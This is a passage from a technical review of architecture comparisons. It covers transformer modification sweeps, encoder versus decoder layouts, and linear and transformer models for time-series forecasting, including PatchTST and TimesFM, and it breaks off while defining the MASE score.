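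The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests, including multiple-choice exams, reading comprehension and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Three runs of the baseline with different random seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. Zhao and colleagues treated a modification as different from the baseline if its score was more than two standard deviations from the baseline's mean.

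With 19 comparisons, about one should pass a 5% significance test by luck. The researchers therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. They then trained 12 of the modifications and a new baseline with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how many points each modification's accuracy was above or below the baseline's, which averaged 48.3 at 1.2 billion parameters and was 49.9 at 3 billion.

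| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | cuts attention weights below the uniform level to zero | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.7 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | normalises queries and keys | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | normalises before and after each layer | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | squared activation without a gate | +0.5 | +0.9 |
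| Selective Attention | some heads suppress positions for the others | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | QK-Norm with a different feed-forward gate | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gated Attention + QK-Norm | a gate on each head's output | +0.3 | not run |
| Softmax-Cap | clips extreme attention scores | +0.2 | not run |
| Selective + QK-Norm | both changes together | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Value-Residual | mixes in values from the first layer | +0.2 | not run |
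| GeGLU | a different feed-forward gate | 0.0 | not run |
| DenseFormer | averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.2 | not run |
| Diff-Attn | subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.5 | not run |
| LayerScale | scales each layer's output, starting near zero | −0.9 | not run |
| HyperConnections | parallel streams between layers | −2.0 | diverged |
| AttnRes | attention over earlier layers' outputs | −6.1 | −6.7 |
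| SSMax | rescales attention scores by sequence length | −6.2 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each position | −16.1 | −18.0 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven were within two standard deviations of it. After the correction, only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as better, and five of the six worse modifications still counted as worse. At 3 billion parameters, all three HybridNorm runs, each with a different seed, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 as the values inside the network grew without limit. The likely cause is HybridNorm's normalisation after the feed-forward layer, which is known to let activations grow with depth.

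#### How firm the two improvements are

The corrected test treats the standard deviation as known, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the test is less strict than it looks. HybridNorm has only one run at 1.2 billion. After allowing for this uncertainty, the probability of a lead as large as HybridNorm's arising by chance is about 11% if the spread comes from the baseline runs alone, and about 1% if it also uses the repeated runs of Softpick and QK-Norm. Both are above the 0.26% threshold needed to correct for 19 comparisons.

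Softpick has stronger support. It averaged 49.19 over three runs against the baseline's 48.29, and a standard test for small samples gives a p-value of 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues argue that this second test needs no correction because it concerns one method. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was among the best performers, and correcting for that by multiplying the p-value by 19 raises it to about 10%. Softpick's lead is still probably real, because it reappeared at 3 billion.

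The study also describes its noise floor inconsistently. The main text says the seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but an appendix says the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the true spread between independent runs may be wider than 0.21 points.

#### What the 3-billion check adds

All seven of the promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline. These results are weaker evidence than seven independent confirmations because they share one baseline run. If that run did half a point worse than usual by chance, every lead is half a point too large. The leads are at least four times the noise floor measured at 1.2 billion parameters, so a bad baseline run probably doesn't explain all of them.

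The ranking changed between the two sizes. QK-Norm with GeGLU was within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters and came first at 3 billion, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. With one run per method, noise could account for much of this change. Both sizes also trained on the same 23 billion tokens, about 19 per parameter for the smaller models and 8 for the larger ones, so the comparison varies training per parameter as well as size.

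Most modifications do not help, but normalising the queries and keys and changing a gate function gained 1 or 2 points. The baseline gained only 1.6 points when its size rose from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, so these changes helped about as much as making the model two and a half times larger, with almost no extra computation per step.

### Sigmoid attention: a small rise in loss, a collapse in accuracy

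Sigmoid attention is the study's most striking failure. Softmax attention weights must add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. The sigmoid version computes each weight separately and divides it by the sequence length. This raised the loss on held-out text from 2.489 to 2.547, which Zhao and colleagues give as 2.4%, but accuracy fell by 16 points. SSMax raised the loss by 3.0%, and accuracy fell by 6 points. Accuracy fell about as much with AttnRes as with SSMax, but the loss rose by 13%, enough to signal a problem.

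Tay and colleagues had already found that loss predicts other skills poorly when whole architectures are compared. Narang and colleagues found an example among small modifications, where transparent attention raised the final loss by only 2% but cut the SuperGLUE score by 17 points.

The 0.058 rise in the loss is more significant than 2.4% suggests. Judging by how slowly Bae and colleagues' transformer of similar size improved with more data, sigmoid attention raised the loss about as much as removing two fifths of the training data would. That still cannot account for the drop in accuracy. Sigmoid attention averaged 32.2 across the 12 tests, most of which are multiple choice, and guessing would average roughly 30.

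Zhao and colleagues suggest that without softmax the model cannot concentrate on one earlier token, as LAMBADA requires. Accuracy on that test fell from 42% to almost zero. But LAMBADA is one of 12 tests, so that fall accounts for only 3.5 points of the average drop. They report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11, which add at most 7.3 points to the average drop and leave about 5 points unexplained.

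Another possible cause is the sequence length in the formula. Training and validation used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and most test questions are much shorter. For a 100-token question, dividing by 100 instead of 1,024 makes each attention weight about ten times larger than in training. SSMax also has the sequence length in its formula, and it is the other method whose loss looked acceptable while its accuracy fell. If this explanation is right, both failures come from how the formulas handle short inputs, and they are weaker evidence about replacing softmax in general. Either way, a developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the problem.

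Loss was no better for identifying the best designs. Retraining the baseline on a different make of chip changed its average accuracy by 0.01 points and its loss by 0.015. Softpick and QK-Norm improved the loss by 0.008 and 0.012, less than the change from switching chips.

### The objection that nobody tuned the modifications

The strongest criticism of both studies, which also applies to Tay and colleagues' sweep, is that every modification had to use settings that suit the baseline. A new design that needs a lower learning rate will therefore look worse than it is.

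Narang and colleagues tested the objection on the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. With the shared settings, its early loss was 2.40, compared with the baseline's 2.18. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two beat the first attempt. The best reached 2.265 with 2 repetitions instead of 16 and a slightly larger model. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap, but it removed most of the repetition that defines the design.

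They also argued that a useful improvement should work without special settings, and that if settings were the whole problem, a few of the modifications would have done well by chance. The first argument is reasonable for a developer who wants to add a part to an existing model without retuning it, but it does not show which design would be best after equal tuning effort. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the shared settings are close to the best ones for the baseline and so are more likely to hurt a different design than to help it.

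Another reason Zhao and colleagues give for keeping the recipe fixed is that tuning each method separately would mix the effects of recipe and architecture, which the experiment is meant to separate. They accept that a design which diverged at 3 billion parameters might train well with other settings. LayerScale's inventors had tuned its starting value together with their other hyperparameters.

Some modifications also differed from their published versions. HyperConnections was tested without part of its mixing mechanism because the shared code could not support it, and its originally reported gains were in a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Its score is therefore poor evidence against the original method.

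The modifications were tested without tuning, so the results are lower bounds on what each one can do. Improvements are informative because they appeared despite this handicap, but failures show only that a design does not work with standard settings.

### Does the decoder-only layout itself win?

Narang and colleagues gave every variant an encoder and a decoder, and the Tencent team gave every variant only a decoder. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared those layouts directly, with three kinds of transformer:

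- a causal decoder, which is the plain decoder-only transformer;
- a non-causal decoder, which is the same stack with a changed mask, so that the tokens of the prompt can attend to one another in both directions;
- an encoder-decoder.

The training objective matters as much as the attention mask. A model can learn to predict every next token, only the tokens after a random split point (the prefix objective), or short hidden spans (the masked objective). Next-token prediction gets a training signal from every token, the prefix objective from half of them on average, and the masked objective from about 18%. Wang and colleagues held the number of tokens read constant, so their results include the effect of these differences.

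Each model trained on 168 billion tokens of C4 with about the same compute. An encoder and a decoder each process only part of the text, so an encoder-decoder can have twice as many layers for the same number of operations. The encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoders had 4.8 billion, so it also needed over twice the memory. Each model then went through multitask fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens from many tasks written as prompts.

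The table gives average accuracy on new tasks with no examples in the prompt. EAI-Eval is a set of about 30 tasks from EleutherAI, a research group. T0-Eval is a set of 11 tasks from an earlier project on multitask fine-tuning.

| Architecture | Pretraining objective | EAI-Eval after pretraining | EAI-Eval after fine-tuning | T0-Eval after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
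| Causal decoder | masked | not reported at 168 billion tokens | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | prefix | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | masked | not reported at 168 billion tokens | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | prefix | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | masked | not reported at 168 billion tokens | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

The causal decoder performed best straight after pretraining, but after multitask fine-tuning the encoder-decoder with the masked objective was ahead of the plain decoder by 0.9 points on EAI-Eval and 9 points on T0-Eval, and was the best design overall.

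The encoder-decoder's lead depends on its pretraining objective, so the architecture cannot be ranked by itself. With the prefix objective, it was the worst model in the table after fine-tuning, scoring nearly 15 points lower on T0-Eval than the same architecture pretrained with the masked objective.

A decoder can gain part of this advantage. Wang and colleagues took the causal decoder, changed its mask so that prompt tokens could attend in both directions, and trained it on the masked objective for another 51 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 52.3 on EAI-Eval and 54.9 on T0-Eval, compared with 51.3 and 52.1 for a decoder trained on next-token prediction for the same number of extra tokens. The converted model had the highest EAI-Eval score of any model they trained, but it remained almost 6 points behind the encoder-decoder on T0-Eval.

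#### Encoder-decoders with modern recipes

Newer work at larger scale mostly confirms the split between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compares the two layouts at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a 1.6-trillion-token dataset. The decoder-only models used compute more efficiently in pretraining, though the encoder-decoders scaled comparably. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, the encoder-decoders matched or beat the decoder-only models and needed much less compute to run.

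In Wang and colleagues' 2022 comparison, encoder-decoders trained with the prefix objective came last. In the newer study, the same combination was competitive once the researchers adopted training methods from recent decoder-only models, so the 2022 failure was probably due to the training methods rather than the encoder-decoder architecture.

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) avoids pretraining from scratch by converting decoder-only models from Google's Gemma 2 family into encoder-decoders. An encoder and decoder of 2 billion parameters each beat the 2-billion decoder-only original by about 7% after instruction tuning. The pair takes a similar amount of computation to run but has about twice the parameters, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Pairing a 9-billion encoder with a 2-billion decoder improved results by more than another 3%.

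These results favour the encoder-decoder only after a particular kind of fine-tuning. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* used FLAN, a collection of mostly academic language datasets, the kind of data that Chung suspected suits separate weights for input and output. The causal design is also more practical for long conversations, because a decoder can store its computations for earlier turns and add to them. An encoder has to process the whole history again after each turn, because every token attends to later ones.

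#### Encoders and decoders trained as pairs

The cleanest test of the attention mask is Ettin, a set of paired encoder-only and decoder-only transformers. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the pairs at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair had the same layers, data and schedule, and differed only in the mask and the objective, which was to predict masked tokens for the encoder and the next token for the decoder.

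Encoders did better on classification and on retrieval, the task of finding the passage that answers a query. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder 88.2, so using the right mask helped more than a 2.7-fold increase in size. Decoders had the higher average on the text-generation tests, but some encoders did better on the multiple-choice science questions included in that average. On a hard set of these questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder of the same size scored 33.6.

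Weller and colleagues then tried to convert encoders and decoders into each other by training each on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens. Converted decoders came close to real encoders on retrieval (41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters) but barely improved on classification. Converted encoders matched real decoders on generation at 68 million parameters but trailed by more than 6 points at 1 billion. At that size, the converted encoder solved 18.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 32.0% for the real decoder.

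The gap on generation thus grew with scale, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the initial choice of layout stopped mattering. But the 50 billion tokens used for conversion are only about 2.5% of the original training, so the experiment does not rule out that a longer conversion would succeed. The comparison also depends on the amount of pretraining. Weller and colleagues discuss a concurrent study, trained on only 100 billion tokens, in which starting with next-token prediction and then switching to the masked objective was better in nearly all cases. They attribute this to next-token prediction providing more training signal per token when data is limited.

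Large decoders still top many retrieval leaderboards because developers have trained decoders with 7 billion parameters or more but almost no encoders of that size. Weller and colleagues expect that a 3-billion-parameter encoder would beat them. Whether or not they are right, a leaderboard led by plain decoders can reflect which models developers chose to enlarge.

### Learning a non-linearity for each task

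All of these studies compare designs that people invented, whereas Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, let training find the design. The baseline was a small GPT-2-style decoder-only transformer. Without its non-linear functions, such as the feed-forward activation and the attention softmax, a transformer would be little more than a linear model, so changing these functions greatly changes its inductive bias.

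The researchers first replaced the fixed functions with curves made of short straight segments and adjusted the heights of the joints by gradient descent. To discourage curves that suited only one set of weights, they trained the weights on most of the data and the curves on the rest, and shared the curves across several networks with different seeds. They then froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch in the usual way.

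The gains were large on artificial algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, looking up a value in a list, checking whether brackets balance and evaluating nested arithmetic modulo 7. On addition and nested arithmetic, networks with learned curves converged two to three times faster than the plain transformer. On some tasks the plain transformer learned the training examples perfectly but still made mistakes on new ones, and the learned curves fixed that. They also made results vary much less between random seeds.

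In the hardest test, the network had to copy sequences longer than any it had trained on. The weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and the curves on sequences of up to 15. The resulting design copied sequences of 16 to 20 tokens more accurately than the baseline, though not reliably.

Curves learned for one algorithmic task seldom helped on another unless the two were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many did worse than the plain transformer. An architecture can be much better than the plain transformer at one task but handle fewer tasks well.

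The gains on ordinary language were small. The language models had four layers of width 512 and roughly 13 million parameters outside the table of token vectors, about a hundredth the size of the smaller Tencent models. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the best learned designs predicted the next token more accurately than the plain model in 11 of 12 combinations of depth and width. Most gains were below one percentage point, but two at the largest width reached 2.2 and 2.4 points. The benefit was clearer on computer code than on English, and curves learned on one language dataset worked about as well on the others.

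The useful changes came from the feed-forward layers. Learned replacements for softmax matched the original at best. When Teney and colleagues initialised the learned function to softmax, training barely changed it, which suggests that softmax is close to the best of the similar functions. This agrees with the two modification studies, in which new activation functions often helped and replacing softmax usually hurt. The baseline for the language experiments was not fully plain either, because the researchers had added short convolutions along the sequence after finding that they clearly improved it.

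The algorithmic results come from even smaller networks, with two layers, a width of at most 128 and fewer than 400,000 parameters. Teney and colleagues accept that the effects may vanish with more data. On TinyStories, the advantage of the learned curves was largest early in training and then shrank.

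## Forecasting models trained on one dataset at a time

Many time series have structure that a designer can identify in advance, such as a daily cycle, a weekly cycle or a slow trend. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built some of this structure into transformers. A single layer of weighted sums then beat those models on the standard benchmarks, and a plainer transformer soon caught up with it.

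In the standard task, a model receives the last *L* values of one or more series (the history window) and forecasts the next *T* values (the horizon). Researchers rescale each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then report the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). The MSE averages the squared differences between forecast and outcome, so it gives large misses more weight than the MAE, which averages the absolute differences. On rescaled data, a model that always forecasts the average has an MSE of about 1 if the future resembles the past.

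Three encoder-decoder transformers led this task one after another:

- *Informer* (2020) introduced sparse attention, which assumes that only a few queries have attention weights worth computing. Its decoder outputs the whole horizon in one pass.
- *Autoformer* (2021) introduced a model that repeatedly splits the series into a moving-average trend and a seasonal remainder. In place of attention, it compares the series with delayed copies of itself and combines the stretches that match best.
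- Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *FEDformer*, kept the split into trend and season but applied attention to a random selection of the series' frequencies instead of its time steps.

Each reported a large gain. Autoformer's was 38% on six benchmarks, and FEDformer then cut the error by another 14.8%.

### One layer of weighted sums

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that these gains had little to do with attention. The older models in the comparisons forecast one step at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, so their errors accumulated. The new transformers forecast the whole horizon at once.

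To test this, they gave the same advantage to the simplest model they could think of. It predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the history window, using the same weights for every series in a dataset. With a window of 336 steps and a horizon of 96, it has 32,256 weights. If the window holds two weeks of hourly electricity demand, the model could forecast 8 a.m. tomorrow by giving each of the 14 earlier 8 a.m. values a weight of 1/14 and all other values a weight of zero.

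There were also two variants, NLinear and DLinear. NLinear subtracts the window's last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast. DLinear splits the input into a trend and a remainder, as Autoformer does, and uses separate weights for each.

The table shows how much lower the best linear model's MSE was than that of the best of five transformers. Each range covers four forecast horizons, from 24 to 60 weeks for Illness and from 96 to 720 steps for the other datasets.

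| Dataset | Contents | Series | Time steps | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | hourly road occupancy, San Francisco area | 862 | 17,544 | 26–30% |
| Electricity | hourly use by individual customers | 321 | 26,304 | 17–27% |
| Weather | readings every 10 minutes, Germany | 21 | 52,696 | 19–23% |
| ETTm1 | load and oil temperature of power equipment, every 15 minutes | 7 | 69,680 | 17–22% |
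| ETTm2 | same | 7 | 69,680 | 13–18% |
| ETTh1 | same, hourly | 7 | 17,420 | 1–13% |
| ETTh2 | same, hourly | 7 | 17,420 | 14–26% |
| Exchange | daily exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 34–46% |
| Illness | weekly US figures on flu-like illness | 7 | 966 | 34–48% |

One transformer score in the paper, Pyraformer's MSE of 1.420 on Illness at the shortest horizon, is better than the best linear score. It must be a mistake, because the reported MAE is 2.012, and the square of the MAE cannot exceed the MSE.

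The comparison gave the linear models 336 past steps and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues justified this by showing that the transformers did no better, and sometimes worse, with longer windows. But the longer window explains part of the linear models' result on ETTh1. In a separate test with 96 steps, the basic linear model's MSE on that dataset ranged from 0.400 to 0.515, slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.376 to 0.506. On Exchange, the linear model stayed far ahead of the transformers even with the short window. A rule that repeats the last known value also stayed far ahead, beating every transformer by about 45% at the shortest horizon.

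#### Shuffling the past

Zeng and colleagues blamed attention itself, arguing that position encodings only partly restore the order of past values. To test this, they randomly shuffled the values in the history window, which should make a model that relies on their order do much worse.

On Exchange, shuffling the past values raised the linear model's error by 27% on average but changed the error of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer by only about 0.1%, so these transformers made almost no use of the order of the past. On ETTh1, which has a clear daily cycle, the error rose by 81% for the linear model, 73% for FEDformer, 57% for Autoformer and 2% for Informer. FEDformer and Autoformer, which have seasonal structure built in, therefore did use the order of a periodic series, while Informer, which has no such structure, barely used it.

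Informer also improved as Zeng and colleagues simplified it. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, its MSE fell from 0.865 to 0.613 when linear layers replaced attention, to 0.454 when only the input embedding and linear layers remained, and to 0.400 with a single linear layer.

Autoformer's split into trend and season helped in a small model, DLinear. A moving average is a weighted sum, so DLinear can represent the same forecasts as the basic linear model, and the split affects only which of them training produces. At 720 steps, the split lowered the MSE from 0.624 to 0.472 on ETTh1 and from 0.964 to 0.643 on Exchange. On Traffic and Electricity, by far the largest datasets, the two models had identical scores at every horizon, as theory predicts for a bias that enough data can override.

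*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) confirmed that linear models learn periodic patterns well, but found that they struggle with series that have no period and with datasets whose series have different periods.

### PatchTST: a plain encoder with different input

The transformers' defenders soon had a better answer than more seasonal machinery. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, took a plain encoder-only transformer and changed mainly what goes into it. Their model, PatchTST, has two main features:

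- **Patches.** Each token covers 16 consecutive values, and a new token starts every 8 values. A window of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens instead of 336, which cuts the number of attention scores by a factor of 64. On Traffic, training was 22 times faster.
- **Channel independence.** The model forecasts each series from its own past alone, with the same weights for all of them. The 862 Traffic sensors become 862 separate sources of training examples.

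PatchTST also rescales each history window before processing it and reverses the rescaling in the forecast. Its MSE was about 20% lower overall than that of the best earlier transformers, even though Nie and colleagues reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six window lengths and kept the best results. PatchTST also improved as its window grew, which counts against the argument that attention inevitably loses the order of a series.

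Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with only one of the linear models, DLinear. The next table adds NLinear from the paper by Zeng and colleagues and averages the MSE over the four horizons. PatchTST and the linear models use 336 past steps, though the linear models may use a different window for Illness.

| Dataset | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.604 | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.396 |
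| Electricity | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| Weather | 0.310 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| ETTm1 | 0.382 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| ETTm2 | 0.292 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| Illness | 2.597 | 2.169 | 1.731 | 1.539 |

PatchTST beats the better linear model by 9% on Traffic and 7% on Weather. On the four ETT datasets the two are within 4% of each other, and NLinear is slightly ahead on ETTh1. PatchTST mostly gains more on larger datasets, as expected of the more flexible model, but it also leads by 11% on Illness, the smallest dataset.

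PatchTST has plain transformer layers but handles the data in a specialised way. Removing channel independence raised its MSE on Traffic at 96 steps from 0.367 to 0.595, worse than FEDformer's 0.576, while removing patches raised it only to 0.397. Channel independence is a strong restriction because it prevents the model from using one road's data to forecast another's. The linear models have it too. But on Weather, the same encoder without patches or channel independence still averaged an MSE of 0.252, well below FEDformer's 0.310.

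*Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* removed self-attention and kept only cross-attention, which connects the forecast to the history.

### Encoder-only against decoder-only

PatchTST has no causal mask, so its success is weak evidence about GPT-style models. *The Power of Architecture* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six attention layouts, including encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder transformers, on all nine datasets except Exchange.

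They held nearly everything else fixed. Every model used patches, channel independence, the same rescaling, learned position encodings, an input of 512 past steps (120 for the Illness dataset), a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.001 and six layers in total. Every model forecast the whole horizon at once, so the decoder-only model did not generate its forecast step by step as GPT does.

The encoder-only model came first, counting ties, in nine of the 16 averages (eight datasets, two error measures), and the decoder-only model came first in none. In the full results, which also list each horizon, the encoder-only model came first in 38 of 80 comparisons and the decoder-only model in four, all on ETTm1 at the two shortest horizons.

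These counts hide how the gap varies with the amount of data.

| Dataset | Numbers in the dataset | Encoder-only MSE | Decoder-only MSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 7 thousand | 1.342 | 2.124 | +58% |
| ETTh1 | 122 thousand | 0.474 | 0.552 | +16% |
| ETTh2 | 122 thousand | 0.393 | 0.441 | +12% |
| ETTm1 | 488 thousand | 0.363 | 0.401 | +10% |
| ETTm2 | 488 thousand | 0.290 | 0.324 | +12% |
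| Weather | 1.1 million | 0.233 | 0.245 | +5% |
| Electricity | 8.4 million | 0.158 | 0.159 | +1% |
| Traffic | 15.1 million | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0% |

The datasets differ in more than size, so Shen and colleagues also retrained the models on 5% to 100% of the training data from the three largest. The decoder-only model was far behind with little data but caught up as the data grew. For this one architectural choice, the evidence fits version (a) of the claim, in which the gap shrinks to nothing.

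The size of the gap on Illness, the smallest dataset, also depends on the type of normalisation. Switching types lowered the decoder-only model's MSE from 2.124 to 1.770. The published averages do not include the spread across random seeds.

Step-by-step forecasting was much worse, raising the decoder-only model's MSE from 0.245 to 0.543 on Weather and from 0.159 to 0.465 on Electricity. The published Traffic scores for this method are identical to those for Illness, evidently a copying error, but the method was also worse on every other dataset. Shen and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from step to step, and to training the model on true past values when it has to rely on its own forecasts in use.

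### Large pretrained models on the same benchmarks

A model can also get more data by training on other datasets first. Nie and colleagues tried this on a small scale with PatchTST. For 96-step forecasts, pretraining on Electricity lowered its MSE on Weather from 0.152 to 0.145 but raised its MSE on Traffic from 0.367 to 0.388.

In *Scaling Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chakraborty, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) compared five small transformers trained from scratch with much larger models, several of them pretrained. They concluded that large pretrained models significantly outperform small ones. Their best performer was LLM4TS, which adapts the language model GPT-2 to forecasting. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest MSE of the pretrained models on all four ETT datasets.

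Their own results weaken that conclusion. Timer, a large model trained from scratch on ETTh1, scored 0.393 on that dataset against LLM4TS's 0.404. ETSformer, a small transformer with exponential smoothing built in, scored 0.304 on ETTm1 against 0.343.

The small baselines also look undertrained. PatchTST's average MSE on Traffic was 0.532 in this study, but 0.391 in the 512-step version that Nie and colleagues published. Compared with the published scores, LLM4TS is at most 3% better on the ETT datasets and worse on Weather and Electricity. Chakraborty and colleagues state their conclusions as theorems, but the main text gives no proofs and mostly restates the benchmark results.

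Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data and found no evidence that language models generally replace specialised models. For forecasting, the review relies mainly on an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who removed or replaced the language model in three forecasters, including GPT4TS, which Chakraborty and colleagues also tested. Across 13 datasets, the versions without a language model did better in most comparisons and trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. Randomly resetting the pretrained weights did not make the forecasts worse, and shuffling the input barely changed them, as with the earlier transformers on Exchange.

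This is good evidence that knowledge of language contributes little to those forecasters. It is weaker evidence for specialised architectures, because the winners were cut-down versions of the same models, not designs with more built-in knowledge of time series. Rezaee also notes that the result may not extend to other forecasters built on language models. The experiment did not test models pretrained on numerical series.

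### Why small benchmarks cannot settle the question of scale

The nine datasets together contain about 26 million numbers, roughly a thousandth of the 23 billion tokens the Tencent team used to train each of its language models. None of these studies fitted a scaling exponent for a specialised forecaster and a plain one.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the transformers lacked data. They trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic instead of the full training set, and the error was lower with the shorter set in seven of eight comparisons. They concluded that the amount of data was not what limited these models. But the shorter set was only 29% smaller, and under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, that cut would raise the error by just 3%. Other differences between the two periods could easily hide an effect that small.

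Small data is also where built-in structure should help most, so the specialised transformers' defeat here is more informative than a win would have been. A win would not have shown that they would still win with a thousand times the data. FEDformer is built on the correct assumption that series have trends and seasons, but it has about 20 million parameters to fit. DLinear has about 140,000 at the same window and horizon, and its restriction to weighted sums is itself a strong inductive bias. A specialised design can therefore be worse than a simpler one even when its assumptions are true.

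*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the field for competing on fixed datasets, fixed horizons and averaged errors, and warns that better scores could become the goal in themselves. The test sets are also very short. The Illness test set, the last fifth of the data, is about 193 weeks long, enough for only three non-overlapping 60-week horizons. The last fifth of ETTh1 is less than five months of hourly data, and the longest horizon is a month. A model that does 10% better than its rival in one of those months and equally well in the others leads by about 2%, which is as large as many of the differences between the best models on that dataset.

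## Pretrained forecasting models ranked on public benchmarks

Since 2023 several companies have trained forecasting models on hundreds of billions of numbers from many sources, so that one model can forecast new series without further training. This gives the plain transformer the scale that the datasets in the previous section lacked. But each company uses its own data and methods, so a ranking of these models compares their architectures only indirectly.

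### TimesFM: predicting the next patch

*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google's TimesFM, which works much like a GPT-style language model. It cuts a series into patches of 32 consecutive values, and a small network turns each patch into a vector. The vectors pass through standard transformer layers with a causal mask. At each patch, another small network outputs a forecast of the next 128 values.

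Two weeks of hourly electricity demand is 336 values, or ten and a half 32-value patches. The model pads the series with 16 masked values, reads 11 patches and forecasts the next 128 hours. For a longer forecast, it adds its own output to the history and runs again. A 256-step forecast takes two rounds, but would take eight if output patches were as short as input patches. When Das and colleagues forecast 512 steps of the ETT datasets, the error fell steadily as they lengthened the output patch from 8 to 128.

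Every patch supplies a training example. The model has to predict values 33 to 160 after the first patch, values 65 to 192 after the second, and so on. The researchers also masked a random number of values at the start of each series so that the model would learn to handle histories of any length up to 512.

The original TimesFM had 200 million parameters. Wikipedia page views made up about 98% of the roughly 380 billion values in its corpus, but training sampled other sources far more heavily than their share, and a fifth of the training examples were synthetic. Removing the synthetic series made almost no difference on the hourly ETT datasets but clearly worsened forecasts on the 15-minute ones. Das and colleagues attribute this to the real data, most of which comes at common intervals such as an hour or a day. The architecture has no built-in daily cycle, so the model depends on training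 data with cycles of many lengths.

The first zero-shot results were close to those of models fitted to each dataset. TimesFM had the lowest average error on 18 datasets from the Monash archive, but its lead over N-BEATS, a specialised forecasting network, was within the margin of error. It performed about as well as PatchTST on the ETT data and ARIMA, a classical statistical model, on eight individual time series.

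Google has since changed the model several times. Version 2.5, released in September 2025, went back to 200 million parameters from the 500 million of version 2.0. It accepts 16,000 past values instead of 2,048, according to the release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Jain and Sen (2026) announced the current version in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion values. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), the training data combines a public collection of series, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic data.

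TimesFM-3 is further from a plain transformer than its predecessors. It alternates causal attention along time with attention across related series, so a forecast of ice cream sales can use a schedule of planned promotions. It also fills in blank patches for the whole horizon in one pass, rather than feeding its forecasts back in as input. This avoids the accumulating errors that hurt step-by-step forecasting in Shen and colleagues' tests.

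### The scores and the benchmarks

Both of the usual scores use the seasonal naive forecast as a baseline. This forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) scores forecasts that give a single value for each time step. It is the forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on the history. If repeating yesterday's demand misses by 50 megawatts on average and the model misses by 35, the MASE is 0.7.

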